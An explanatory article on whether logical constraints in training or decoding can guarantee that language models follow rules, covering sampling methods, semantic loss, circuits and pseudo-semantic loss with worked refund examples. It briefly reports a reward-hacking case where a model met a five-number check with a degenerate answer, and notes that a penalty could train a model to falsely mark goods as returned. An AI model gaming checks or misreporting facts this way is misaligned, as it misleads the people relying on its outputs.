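# Can logical constraints in training or decoding guarantee that a language model follows rules?

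## Rules, formal constraints and three kinds of guarantee

Constrained generation is a family of methods for making a language model's output satisfy a condition written in a formal language, such as a JSON schema, the grammar of a programming language or a formula of logic. Developers need it mostly when another program uses the output, such as a database that runs a query the model wrote or a payment system that issues a refund the model ordered. These programs have to parse the output, and a missing bracket that a person would overlook makes a parser stop with an error.

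Suppose a shop's customer-service model can issue refunds by writing a tool call, a short message in the data format JSON that the shop's software executes, for instance `{"action": "refund", "order": 4417, "amount": 80}`. The shop's rules are that a refund may be at most 100 dollars and that the model may refund only goods the customer has returned. Can the shop be certain that the model will follow both rules?

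### How a language model writes

A language model produces text in tokens: words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, prompt included, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. A sampler draws one token from it, appends the token to the text and calls the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the output or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ is therefore a product of steps:

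p(y₁ … yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Every factor also depends on the prompt. If the model has written `{"amount": ` and gives the token `80` a probability of 0.6, then gives the closing brace 0.9, these two tokens contribute 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the product. No step checks the output as a whole, although the refund cap applies to the finished call.

Stating the rule in the prompt changes these probabilities, often greatly, but does not set any of them to zero. The remaining risk depends heavily on the model. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) put JSON schemas into the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and checked each reply with a validation library. Replies that failed were sent back with the error message, for up to three retries. Across all attempts, including retries, the failure rate was 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.9% for Claude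 Opus 4.8, 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The pooled rate of 28.2% mostly reflects Haiku, which produced 878 of the 1,126 failures; without it the rate is 9.3%.

Many of these failures were mild. The most common was a Markdown fence (the marks that set off a block of code) around the JSON. Once Verma stripped the fence, 48% of the fenced replies passed, and most of the rest had a text that was too long for its field. With retries, 948 of 973 runs eventually completed all three steps of the pipeline. That success rate may be good enough for a developer who can allow for retries, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the next refund.

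### From a rule to a constraint

A constraint is a formal test that accepts or rejects a whole output. It stands in for the rule that people have in mind. An output is valid if the constraint accepts it, even if its content is poor. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer to a question. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and the checking program accepted the answer.

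Formal languages differ in what they can express. A propositional formula combines true-or-false statements using "and", "or" and "not". Let R stand for "the call issues a refund" and G for "the call marks the goods as returned". The shop's rule about returned goods then becomes ¬R ∨ G, which means that the call issues no refund or it marks the goods as returned. Of the four combinations of truth values, only R true and G false makes the formula false.

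A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string from left to right, moves from state to state as it goes, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. For the cap, six states are enough if amounts are whole dollars from 1 to 100:

| State | Digits read so far | Accepting? | Moves on the next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | none | no | 1 → A; 2–9 → B |
| A | 1 | yes | 0 → C; 1–9 → D |
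| B | one digit from 2 to 9 | yes | 0–9 → D |
| C | 10 | yes | 0 → D |
| D | 100, or any two-digit number except 10 | yes | none |
| X | anything else | no | none |

Every move missing from the table leads to X, and no path leads out of X. The string 100 takes the path S, A, C, D and passes. The string 250 takes the path S, B, D, X and fails. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, use a three-state automaton to require that a text contain the phrase "gets cold". They note that an automaton can represent any constraint on outputs with a maximum length, and the practical question is how many states it takes. A standard construction can also combine an automaton for the cap with one for the layout of the call, producing a third that accepts only what both accept.

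Without a maximum length, an automaton has no way to keep track of nesting, because brackets can go deeper than it has states to count. A context-free grammar handles this case. It is a set of rewriting rules that generates the valid strings from a start symbol. Suppose the shop lets the model group refunds in lists, and lists within lists:

Value → Amount, or [ Items ]

Items → Value, or Value , Items

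Here Amount is any number that the automaton accepts. The rules can turn Value into [ Items ], then [ Value , Items ], then [ 80 , Items ], and after a few more steps `[80, [20, 45]]`. No sequence of steps produces a list with a missing bracket.

### Where a constraint and its rule come apart

A program can check the cap from the text of the call alone, but to check "only for returned goods" it also needs the shop's returns record. The formula ¬R ∨ G tests only whether the model wrote that the goods came back, and a model can write that when the customer still has them.

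*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls before they run, and includes a refund of this sort. A customer wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The card is a valid payment method on the customer's profile, so a general check allows the call. A check specific to refunds then finds in the order's payment history that the original payment came from a gift card, and blocks the call. The same approach would work for the shop. Its software could first look up order 4417 and, if the record shows no return, impose a constraint that rejects every refund call on that order, though the guarantee would be only as reliable as the record.

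Even when the text is enough to check a rule, people can write the wrong test. The automaton above is too strict because it rejects 79.99, a refund the shop allows. If the shop's limit is 100 dollars per order, the automaton is also too loose, because it accepts two consecutive calls for 80 dollars each.

Constraints in use have these faults too. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) examined a constraint for TypeScript that, among other gaps, doesn't support calling a function before the program defines it. The constraint rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that compiled and that a small model had written without any constraint. A programming language's grammar alone is too permissive, because it accepts well-formed programs that use a value of the wrong type.

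Papers define the technical terms for this differently. Biagiola and colleagues call a constraint "sound" if it accepts only programs that belong to the language and "complete" if it accepts all of them. *SynCode* (2024), which presents a tool for generating text under a grammar, uses "sound" for keeping every valid token and "complete" for rejecting every invalid one, which is nearly the reverse. The terms "too strict" and "too loose" are less likely to be misread.

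### The target distribution

Suppose now that the constraint matches the rule. There are usually many valid outputs, and a system that declined every refund would be perfectly valid and of no use to anyone. Much of the research therefore asks for something more, namely that the model's preferences among the valid outputs survive. The target distribution makes this precise. It is the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the valid ones and rescaled to sum to one:

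p(y | valid) = p(y) / Z if y is valid, and 0 otherwise

Z is the sum of p(y) over all valid outputs. This sum is the satisfaction probability, the chance that an ordinary sample from the model is valid.

Suppose the model gives probability 0.5 to a refund of 250 dollars, 0.3 to a refund of 80, 0.1 to a refund of 50 and 0.1 to declining. The cap removes the 250-dollar refund, so Z is 0.5 and the remaining outputs have target probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A refund of 80 dollars is three times as likely as one of 50 both before and after the restriction. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal as keeping the ratio between any two valid outputs. The target also preserves the model's mistakes, so if the correct refund was 50 dollars, the incorrect refund of 80 is still three times as likely.

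One way to sample from the target is rejection sampling, which draws complete outputs until one is valid and returns that one. This takes 1/Z draws on average, or two in the refund example. The number rises quickly for stricter formats. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for grammatically valid test scripts for the SQLite database, and 2 of 500 samples fit the required grammar.

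To avoid that waste a sampler has to steer while it writes. Under the target distribution, the probability of each next token is proportional to a product of two factors:

p(token | text so far) × p(finished output is valid | text so far, token)

The language model supplies the factor on the left. The factor on the right, the future validity, is hard to compute. Zhang and colleagues explain that an exact value requires summing over all the continuations that satisfy the constraint, and their number grows exponentially with length.

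### Exact, in expectation, in the limit

An exact guarantee means that every output the system returns is valid under stated conditions. It may, for example, hold only if the output finishes before the length limit. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that a decoder that blocks only dead ends can keep opening braces, each of them legal, until it reaches the length limit with an incomplete JSON object. Their decoder also blocks any token that would leave too little room to finish, so it guarantees a valid output within the limit.

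A guarantee in expectation is weaker, because it covers only the probability that an output is valid, averaged over inputs or samples, and any single output may fail. Training alone gives at most this kind of guarantee. Yoon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) for meeting constraints that a program can check. The models' average satisfaction score on the benchmark IFBench rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100. Despite this large gain, they still broke a constraint on more than half of the prompts. The score is also only a measurement, and turning it into a guarantee requires a reason to think that future prompts will resemble the test prompts.

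Compliance rates also depend on whether they count individual constraints or whole sets of constraints. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to twelve constraints at a time. With eight, the models met each individual constraint about 41% of the time and all eight together 5.7% of the time. The second rate is the relevant one for a shop that needs all eight of its rules followed.

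Under a guarantee in the limit, a sampler's output distribution approaches the target distribution as its computation grows without bound. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues propose a sampler that starts from a valid output. In each round, it cuts the current output at a random point, writes a new ending that keeps it valid, and then keeps or discards the change by a rule that weighs the probabilities of the two versions. They prove that the distance to the target shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof does not establish how much distance is left after a given number of rounds, such as ten.

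Validity and correct probabilities are separate properties, and a procedure can have one without the other:

| Procedure | Is every returned output valid? | Do valid outputs keep the model's proportions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | no | yes |
| Always declining the refund | yes | no |
| Token masking | yes, if the output finishes | in general no |
| Rejection sampling | yes, but the wait has no upper bound | yes |
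| Cutting and rewriting a valid output | yes | in the limit |

At each step, token masking sets to zero the probability of every token after which no valid output is possible. This does not preserve the proportions among valid outputs, because masking rescales the probabilities after every token, whereas the target distribution rescales once, over complete outputs. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) therefore defines the two distributions separately. The difference matters less for the shop, which needs validity above all, than for the SQLite scripts, which are meant to find bugs by exercising many different parts of the database. A skewed sample of valid scripts leaves parts of the code untested.

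### Where the methods act

The three main ways to build a constraint into a language model are semantic loss, grammar-constrained decoding and guidance by a tractable probabilistic model. Semantic loss changes the model's weights by adding a training penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the output satisfies the constraint. Sampling is still unrestricted after training, so any guarantee it gives holds only in expectation. Grammar-constrained decoding leaves the weights unchanged and masks invalid tokens at each step. It keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens the same, even if some have far more valid continuations than others. Guidance by a tractable probabilistic model also acts during decoding, but it adjusts those probabilities by estimating how likely each token is to lead to a valid output. In Ctrl-G, the system of Zhang and colleagues, the estimate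 comes from a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model trained to imitate the language model. The sampler multiplies the language model's probability for each token by this estimate.

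## Semantic loss as a training penalty

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced semantic loss for networks that make many yes-or-no predictions at once, such as which edges of a grid belong to a route.

### Definition and a worked example

Such a network outputs one probability pᵢ for each true-or-false variable xᵢ. An assignment gives every variable a value. Semantic loss treats the variables as independent coin flips, so the probability of an assignment is a product with a factor pᵢ for each true variable and 1 − pᵢ for each false one. The sum of these products over all assignments that satisfy the formula α is the satisfaction probability. The loss is minus its natural logarithm, up to a constant factor:

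L(α, p) = −log Σ (over assignments x that satisfy α) Π (xᵢ true) pᵢ × Π (xᵢ false) (1 − pᵢ)

Take the constraint "exactly one of three variables is true" and outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Satisfying assignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| only x₁ true | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| only x₂ true | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| only x₃ true | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 |
| total | 0.582 |

The loss is −log 0.582 = 0.541. The other 0.418 of the probability goes to assignments with no true variable (0.216) or more than one (0.202). These assignments get probability even though the three outputs add up to one, because the loss treats the outputs as independent decisions. Language models break this independence assumption because each token depends on the ones before it, so *Neuro-Symbolic AI with Tractable Deep Generative Models* (Van den Broeck, 2023) uses an approximation for them.

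Developers multiply semantic loss by a weight and add it to the ordinary training loss. In the example, raising the first output by 0.01 raises the satisfaction probability by 0.0046, while raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by 0.0039. Training therefore pushes the largest output up and the others down, without needing a label. Xu and colleagues used this to learn from unlabeled images. With only 100 labeled handwritten digits, the penalty raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But the penalty doesn't depend on which output is correct, so if the 0.7 belongs to the wrong class, the penalty pushes the network further toward the mistake.

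The shop's formula ¬R ∨ G has a similar problem. Suppose a model issues a refund (R) with probability 0.9 and marks the goods as returned (G) with probability 0.4. The formula fails only if R is true and G is false, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the satisfaction probability is 0.46 and the loss is 0.777. The model can lower the loss by issuing fewer refunds or by marking goods as returned more often. The second change has a stronger effect, because raising the probability of G by 0.01 raises the satisfaction probability by 0.009, while lowering the probability of R by 0.01 raises it by 0.006. Unless the training data counteract this effect, the penalty trains the model to mark goods as returned when they weren't.

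### The axioms behind the formula

Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, their definition is the only function that satisfies a list of axioms. For a single variable, the axioms require the loss to match cross-entropy, the usual loss for labeled data, which is −log p if the variable should be true and −log(1 − p) if it should be false. Two symmetry axioms make the constant the same for every variable and its negation. Losses for constraints on separate variables have to add up, so in the example, "only x₁ true" has a loss of −log 0.7 − log 0.8 − log 0.9 = 0.685, which is −log 0.504. If two formulas can't both be true, exp(−loss) for "one or the other" has to be the sum of their separate values. For the whole constraint in the example, exp(−loss) is therefore 0.504 + 0.054 + 0.024 = 0.582.

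The other axioms are that a formula that is always true has zero loss, that an assignment has zero loss if the network predicts it with certainty, and that a stricter formula never has a lower loss than a looser one. The theorem depends heavily on the axiom about alternatives, which comes close to assuming that exp(−loss) is a probability. The theorem gives the penalty a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that this penalty trains networks better than other penalties would.

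The axiom about stricter formulas implies that two logically equivalent formulas have the same loss, because each is at least as strict as the other. Penalties based on fuzzy logic, which replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on degrees of truth, lack this property. Xu and colleagues tried a version in which "a and b" becomes max(0, a + b − 1), "a or b" becomes min(a + b, 1) and "not a" becomes 1 − a. With outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, "exactly one" has a truth value of 0.4 if it is written as a list of the three cases, but a truth value of 1, and therefore no penalty, if it is written as "at least one, and no two together". In their experiments the fuzzy penalty stayed at or near a constant and gave the network nothing to learn from.

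*Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that adding clauses a formula already implies does not change its satisfaction probability.

### Weighted model counting

The sum in the definition is called a weighted model count, because logicians call an assignment that satisfies a formula a model of that formula. Computing the sum directly means checking 2ⁿ assignments for n variables. If every variable has probability 1/2, the weighted count is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, so a fast general method for computing it would also quickly count the satisfying assignments of any formula. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

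For many useful formulas there is a shortcut, which is to compile the formula into a circuit. For "exactly one of three", the compiler can split on x₁. If x₁ is true, the other two variables must be false. If x₁ is false, exactly one of the other two must be true. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition gives a circuit that a person can evaluate by hand:

| Node | Calculation | Value |
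|---|---|---|
| A: neither x₂ nor x₃ | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| B: exactly one of x₂, x₃ | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Root | 0.7 × A + 0.3 × B | 0.504 + 0.078 = 0.582 |

A second pass, from the root down, computes the derivative that training needs for every output. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit. For "exactly one of n", this reduces the number of steps from order n² to order n.

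The arithmetic is correct because the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. Decomposable means that the inputs of each product share no variables. If they did, multiplication would treat related events as independent, and "x₁ and x₁" would come out as 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 instead of 0.7. Deterministic means that no two inputs of a sum can be true together. If they could, addition would count some assignments twice, and "x₁ or x₂" would come out as 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 instead of 0.76.

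A circuit is smooth if all inputs of each sum contain the same variables. Smoothness matters when counting satisfying assignments. The formula "x₁ or (x₂ and not x₁)" has three, but a circuit that gives each of the two branches the value 1 counts only two, because the first branch is true for both values of x₂. Replacing x₁ in that branch with "x₁ and (x₂ or not x₂)" corrects the count. The replacement doesn't change the result when computing probabilities, because the added factor is the probability of x₂ plus the probability of not x₂, which is 1 (for example, 0.2 + 0.8).

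"Exactly one" is usually written as four clauses: at least one of the three variables is true, and the variables in each of the three pairs are not both true. The clauses share variables, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.615 instead of the correct 0.582. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) examines this shortcut among others and warns that its error can be arbitrarily large.

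### Why circuits can become too large

The circuit for "exactly one" stays small because, after any number of variables, it only has to track whether one of them was true. If a constraint ties many variables together, the circuit may need a separate branch for each relevant combination of earlier values. Treewidth measures how closely the variables are tied together, based on how far the graph of connections between variables and clauses is from a tree. According to *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (2016), a formula of size n and treewidth k compiles into a decomposable circuit of size at most 2^O(k) × n, a bound that grows linearly with formula size and exponentially with treewidth.

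For some formulas, no compiler can produce a small decomposable circuit. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) constructs such formulas from sparse but highly connected graphs and proves that every decomposable circuit for them has size exponential in the number of variables. The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

Compilation can also fail even when a small circuit exists. Many compilers build a circuit for each clause and combine them step by step. De Colnet and Mengel (2021) prove in *Lower Bounds on Intermediate Results in Bottom-Up Knowledge Compilation* that for some formulas with tiny final circuits, this procedure takes exponential time and space because the intermediate circuits are huge. Sudoku is a practical example. The rules of the 9 × 9 puzzle consist of 810 conditions, each requiring two cells to differ, but according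 to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, no known exact compiler could handle them together as of November 2026.

### What a small loss guarantees

Suppose now that the circuit is available and training has brought the loss close to zero. For one input, the satisfaction probability is exp(−L), where L is the loss on that input. Let e be the mean loss over a set of inputs. Because exp(−L) is a convex function of L, Jensen's inequality says that its mean is at least its value at the mean:

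mean satisfaction probability ≥ exp(−e)

With a mean loss of 0.01, outputs sampled from the network are therefore valid at least 99.0% of the time on average. This bound holds in expectation and guarantees little for any single input. For example, the mean over 1,000 inputs is 0.01 if 999 have zero loss and one has a loss of 10, and on that input the network almost always breaks the rule.

The chance that all outputs comply is much smaller than 99%. If the network samples one output independently for each of 1,000 inputs, this chance is the product of the 1,000 satisfaction probabilities. Each probability is exp(−loss), so a mean loss of 0.01 gives exp(−1,000 × 0.01) = exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A 99% chance that all 1,000 comply would require a mean loss of about 0.00001.

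The bound also applies only when the system samples its outputs. Classifiers usually round each probability to true or false instead, and then the bound can fail. Take the constraint "at least one of ten variables is true" and a network that gives each variable a probability of 0.4. The satisfaction probability is 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 0.994, so the loss is only 0.006. But rounding sets every variable to false, which violates the constraint.

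All of this applies only to inputs on which someone has calculated the loss. For new inputs, testing can give only a statistical bound. If the true violation rate is r, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. After 1,000 tests without a violation, the shop could say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.3%, which allows up to 30 violations a day at 10,000 refund requests a day.

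Such bounds also require future inputs to come from the same source as the tests. A customer who keeps rewording a request until a refund goes through breaks that assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the bounds cover most cases but can't exclude a rare violation with serious consequences, a limit that *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes for guarantees from samples.

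### Building the constraint into the output layer

Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, trace the penalty's lack of an exact guarantee to the moment of prediction, when no logical reasoning takes place. The alternative is to keep the constraint in the network. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with one that computes

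p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability that the network would give to output y for input x, c is 1 if y satisfies the formula and 0 if not, and Z is the sum of q × c over all outputs. An invalid output has probability exactly zero, whatever the network's weights. For a classifier, the layer computes the target distribution exactly. In the "exactly one" example, it divides 0.504, 0.054 and 0.024 by Z = 0.582 and returns 0.866, 0.093 and 0.041.

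The layer represents both q and c as circuits, so q can express dependencies between outputs, which semantic loss ignores. If the two circuits split the variables in the same way, computing Z takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. Hidden Markov models are also circuits of this kind, so similar calculations are possible for text.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with the penalty on routes through a 4 × 4 grid, people's rankings of sushi, and cheapest routes across maps from the video game Warcraft II:

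| Task | Measure | No constraint | Penalty | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid routes | valid | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% |
| | entirely correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
| Sushi rankings | valid | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% |
| | entirely correct | 1.0% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft routes | valid | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% |
| | entirely correct | 55.0% | 59.4% | 78.2% |

The penalty helped a great deal on the first two tasks and little on the third. The layer's construction guarantees 100% validity, so only the gain in correct answers needed an experiment. Even with the layer, most predicted grid routes and sushi rankings were valid but wrong.

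### The penalty and the layer on 18 tasks

In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) made a broader comparison by training classifiers on 18 tasks, including arithmetic with handwritten digits (the names beginning with "mn" in the table), Sudoku and driving scenes. With the correct formula, the layer's predictions were always valid on all 18 tasks. The table gives the share of valid predictions without a constraint and with the penalty, followed by F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect predictions.

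| Task | Valid, no constraint | Valid, penalty | F1, penalty | F1, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bdd-oia | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| bdd-oia-2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| cebab | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| chx | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| cifar10 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| cifar100 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| cle4evr | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| fashion | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
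| kand-logic | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| kand-logic-2 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| mn-add-bin | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| mn-add | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| mn-mul-bin | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| mn-mul | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| road-r | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| sudoku | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| sushi | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| warcraft | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

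The penalty's effect varies widely. It raised validity from 0.06 to 0.88 on the sushi rankings but only from 0.11 to 0.23 on Sudoku, where one wrong digit makes the whole board invalid. Validity reached 1.00 only on two tasks where the unconstrained network already scored 1.00 or close to it. The layer was not always more accurate, and its F1 score was far lower on cifar100, an image classification task. The two versions also have different output layers, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

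Bortolotti and colleagues then replaced the correct formulas with ones that language models had written from descriptions of the tasks. Given detailed descriptions, the best of the three models, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a formula equivalent to the correct one on 16 of 18 tasks. Given less detailed descriptions, it wrote 16 usable formulas, 9 of them equivalent to the correct ones. They still judged validity by the correct formulas, so the results show the effect of each kind of error in the written ones.

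One formula for kand-logic-2 was too strict and accepted only 2% of the assignments it should have. With the penalty, validity fell to 0.42, compared with 0.66 for the unconstrained network. Many correct labels in the training data violated this formula, so the penalty conflicted with the ordinary loss. The layer's predictions all remained valid, since everything the formula accepted was allowed, but the F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.70 because the layer could no longer predict many of the right answers.

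Formulas that were too loose did little harm. On cifar10, two of them accepted about 19 times as many assignments as they should have, but the layer's predictions were still all valid. The training labels obeyed the real constraint, and the network apparently learned from them to avoid the extra assignments. The layer doesn't rule those assignments out, however, so it could still predict them on other inputs.

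The worst results came from formulas that wrongly accepted some assignments and wrongly rejected others. With one such formula for road-r, a task about driving scenes, the penalty lowered the share of valid predictions from 65% to 38%. With the layer, the share was 0%, since every prediction satisfied the faulty formula but violated the correct one. However, the penalty did worse on chx, where another faulty formula left 2% of predictions valid with the penalty and 65% with the layer. In both cases, checking the layer's outputs against the formula it was built from would have found no violations.

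## Semantic loss applied to language models

The circuit calculation works for a classifier because the probability of each output doesn't depend on the other outputs. A node such as "neither x₂ nor x₃" therefore has a single value that the circuit can reuse. In a language model, the probability of a token depends on every token before it, so the same node can have a different value depending on the tokens that came before.

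Even a simple constraint has this problem. Suppose the fifth token of the shop's tool call has to be `refund`. The model gives a probability for the fifth token only after a particular sequence of four tokens, so the total probability of `refund` is a sum over all such sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ of them. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) note in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* that computing the probability of even a single condition like this is #P-hard.

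A developer can still estimate the satisfaction probability by sampling outputs and counting the valid ones. But training also needs the derivative of this estimate with respect to the model's weights, and a check that returns only "valid" or "invalid" has none. Training can instead lower the probability of the samples that failed. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) does this for a model that predicts labels one after another, and penalizes every decision that led to an invalid result. However, violations that don't appear in the samples have no effect on training. If one output in 10,000 is invalid, a batch of 100 samples has about a 1% chance of containing one.

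### Pseudo-semantic loss, step by step

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck keep the circuit but replace the model's distribution with a simpler one built around a sample. For example, suppose a version of the refund model writes just two fields, whether it issues a refund (R) and whether the goods came back (G). The constraint is again ¬R ∨ G. The model issues a refund half the time, and marks the goods as returned in only 20% of the refunds but 80% of the other calls. The only invalid output is a refund without a return, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the satisfaction probability is 0.6.

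The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a sample from the model. Suppose it is a refund without a return.
2. Compute the model's probability for the sample and for every output that differs from it in one token. The sample has probability 0.4. Changing "refund" to "no refund" gives an output with probability 0.1, and so does changing "not returned" to "returned".
3. At each position, divide by the total over the alternatives there. "Refund" gets 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and "not returned" also gets 0.8. These are the probabilities of each token given all the other tokens in the sample, including later ones.
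4. Treat the positions as independent and pass these probabilities through the circuit. The constraint fails with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the local satisfaction probability is 0.36 and the loss is −log 0.36 = 1.02.

In symbols, the local distribution around a sample y gives another output z the probability

p̃(z | y) = Π (over positions i) p(zᵢ | all tokens of y except yᵢ)

Statisticians call such a product a pseudolikelihood, which gives the loss its name. The formal definition averages the local satisfaction probability over all samples y and takes the negative logarithm, but the published algorithm uses one sample at a time.

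Steps 2 and 3 are exact, since the model can compute the probability of any complete output. The circuit's result is also exact for the distribution it receives. The method is approximate because it treats the positions as independent and uses the distribution around a sample in place of the whole distribution. If the model's tokens were independent, the local distribution would be the same around every sample and the result would equal the ordinary semantic loss.

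In the example they are far from independent, and the local result varies greatly with the sample:

| Sample | Probability of drawing it | Local probability of a refund | Local probability of "returned" | Local satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund, not returned (invalid) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| no refund, returned | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| refund, returned | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
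| no refund, not returned | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.696, but the model's outputs are valid only 60% of the time. Using one sample at a time gives a mean loss of 0.46. For ordinary semantic loss, that would guarantee a mean satisfaction probability of at least exp(−0.46), or 63%, which is also above the true 60%. The bound holds for outputs drawn from the local distributions, but not for the shop's refunds, which come from the model itself. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what guarantees the method gives in general.

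They measured how close the approximation is for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, was 80.89 bits for GPT-2 and averaged 35.08 bits for the local distributions. The KL divergence of the local distributions from GPT-2's, which is zero when two distributions agree, averaged 4.8 bits. This low divergence means that the local distributions mostly avoid texts to which GPT-2 gives very low probability. It is a poor measure of how many texts GPT-2 often writes that the local distributions leave out, and the large drop in entropy suggests there are many.

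Step 2 also takes a lot of computation, because the number of outputs to score is the length of the sample times the size of the vocabulary. A Sudoku grid with 81 cells and nine digits has 729 outputs to score, while a 20-token text with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about a million.

### Sudoku, Warcraft routes and toxic words

The 2023 experiments used small models, including two recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one element at a time. For Sudoku, Ahmed and colleagues trained on 9,000 puzzles with ten empty cells each and tested on another 1,000. For Warcraft, the network had to generate a minimum-weight route across a 12 × 12 map, one step at a time. The researchers compared these recurrent networks with networks that predict all outputs at once, trained with and without ordinary semantic loss.

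| Network | Sudoku: solved | Warcraft: cheapest route | Warcraft: valid route |
|---|---|---|---|
| all outputs at once | 16.8% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| the same, with semantic loss | 22.1% | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| one output at a time | 22.4% | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| the same, with pseudo-semantic loss | 28.2% | 66.0% | 79.0% |

Each Sudoku puzzle has one solution, so a valid grid is also a correct one. The penalty raised the share of correct grids by 5.8 percentage points and the share of cheapest routes by 4.0. Switching to writing one step at a time raised the share of valid routes by almost 20 points, and the penalty added only 2.4 more. On the route task, the constraint layer did better than all four networks at producing both valid routes and cheapest ones.

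The third experiment used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The constraint was that the text contain no word from a list of profanities and slurs. Ahmed and colleagues generated 100,000 texts with GPT-2 and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. They trained the model in the ordinary way on the less toxic half and applied the pseudo-semantic loss to the more toxic half. In this experiment they skipped drawing fresh samples, reasoning that small changes to a toxic text usually leave it toxic. To save computation, they also considered only 480 tokens at each position, 470 of them from the toxic list.

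In the test, each model continued every prompt 25 times. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, again as scored by Perspective API. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.1% | 67.3% | 25.85 |
| trained on less toxic text | 14.1% | 35.7% | 28.72 |
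| the same, with pseudo-semantic loss | 9.8% | 20.1% | 28.14 |

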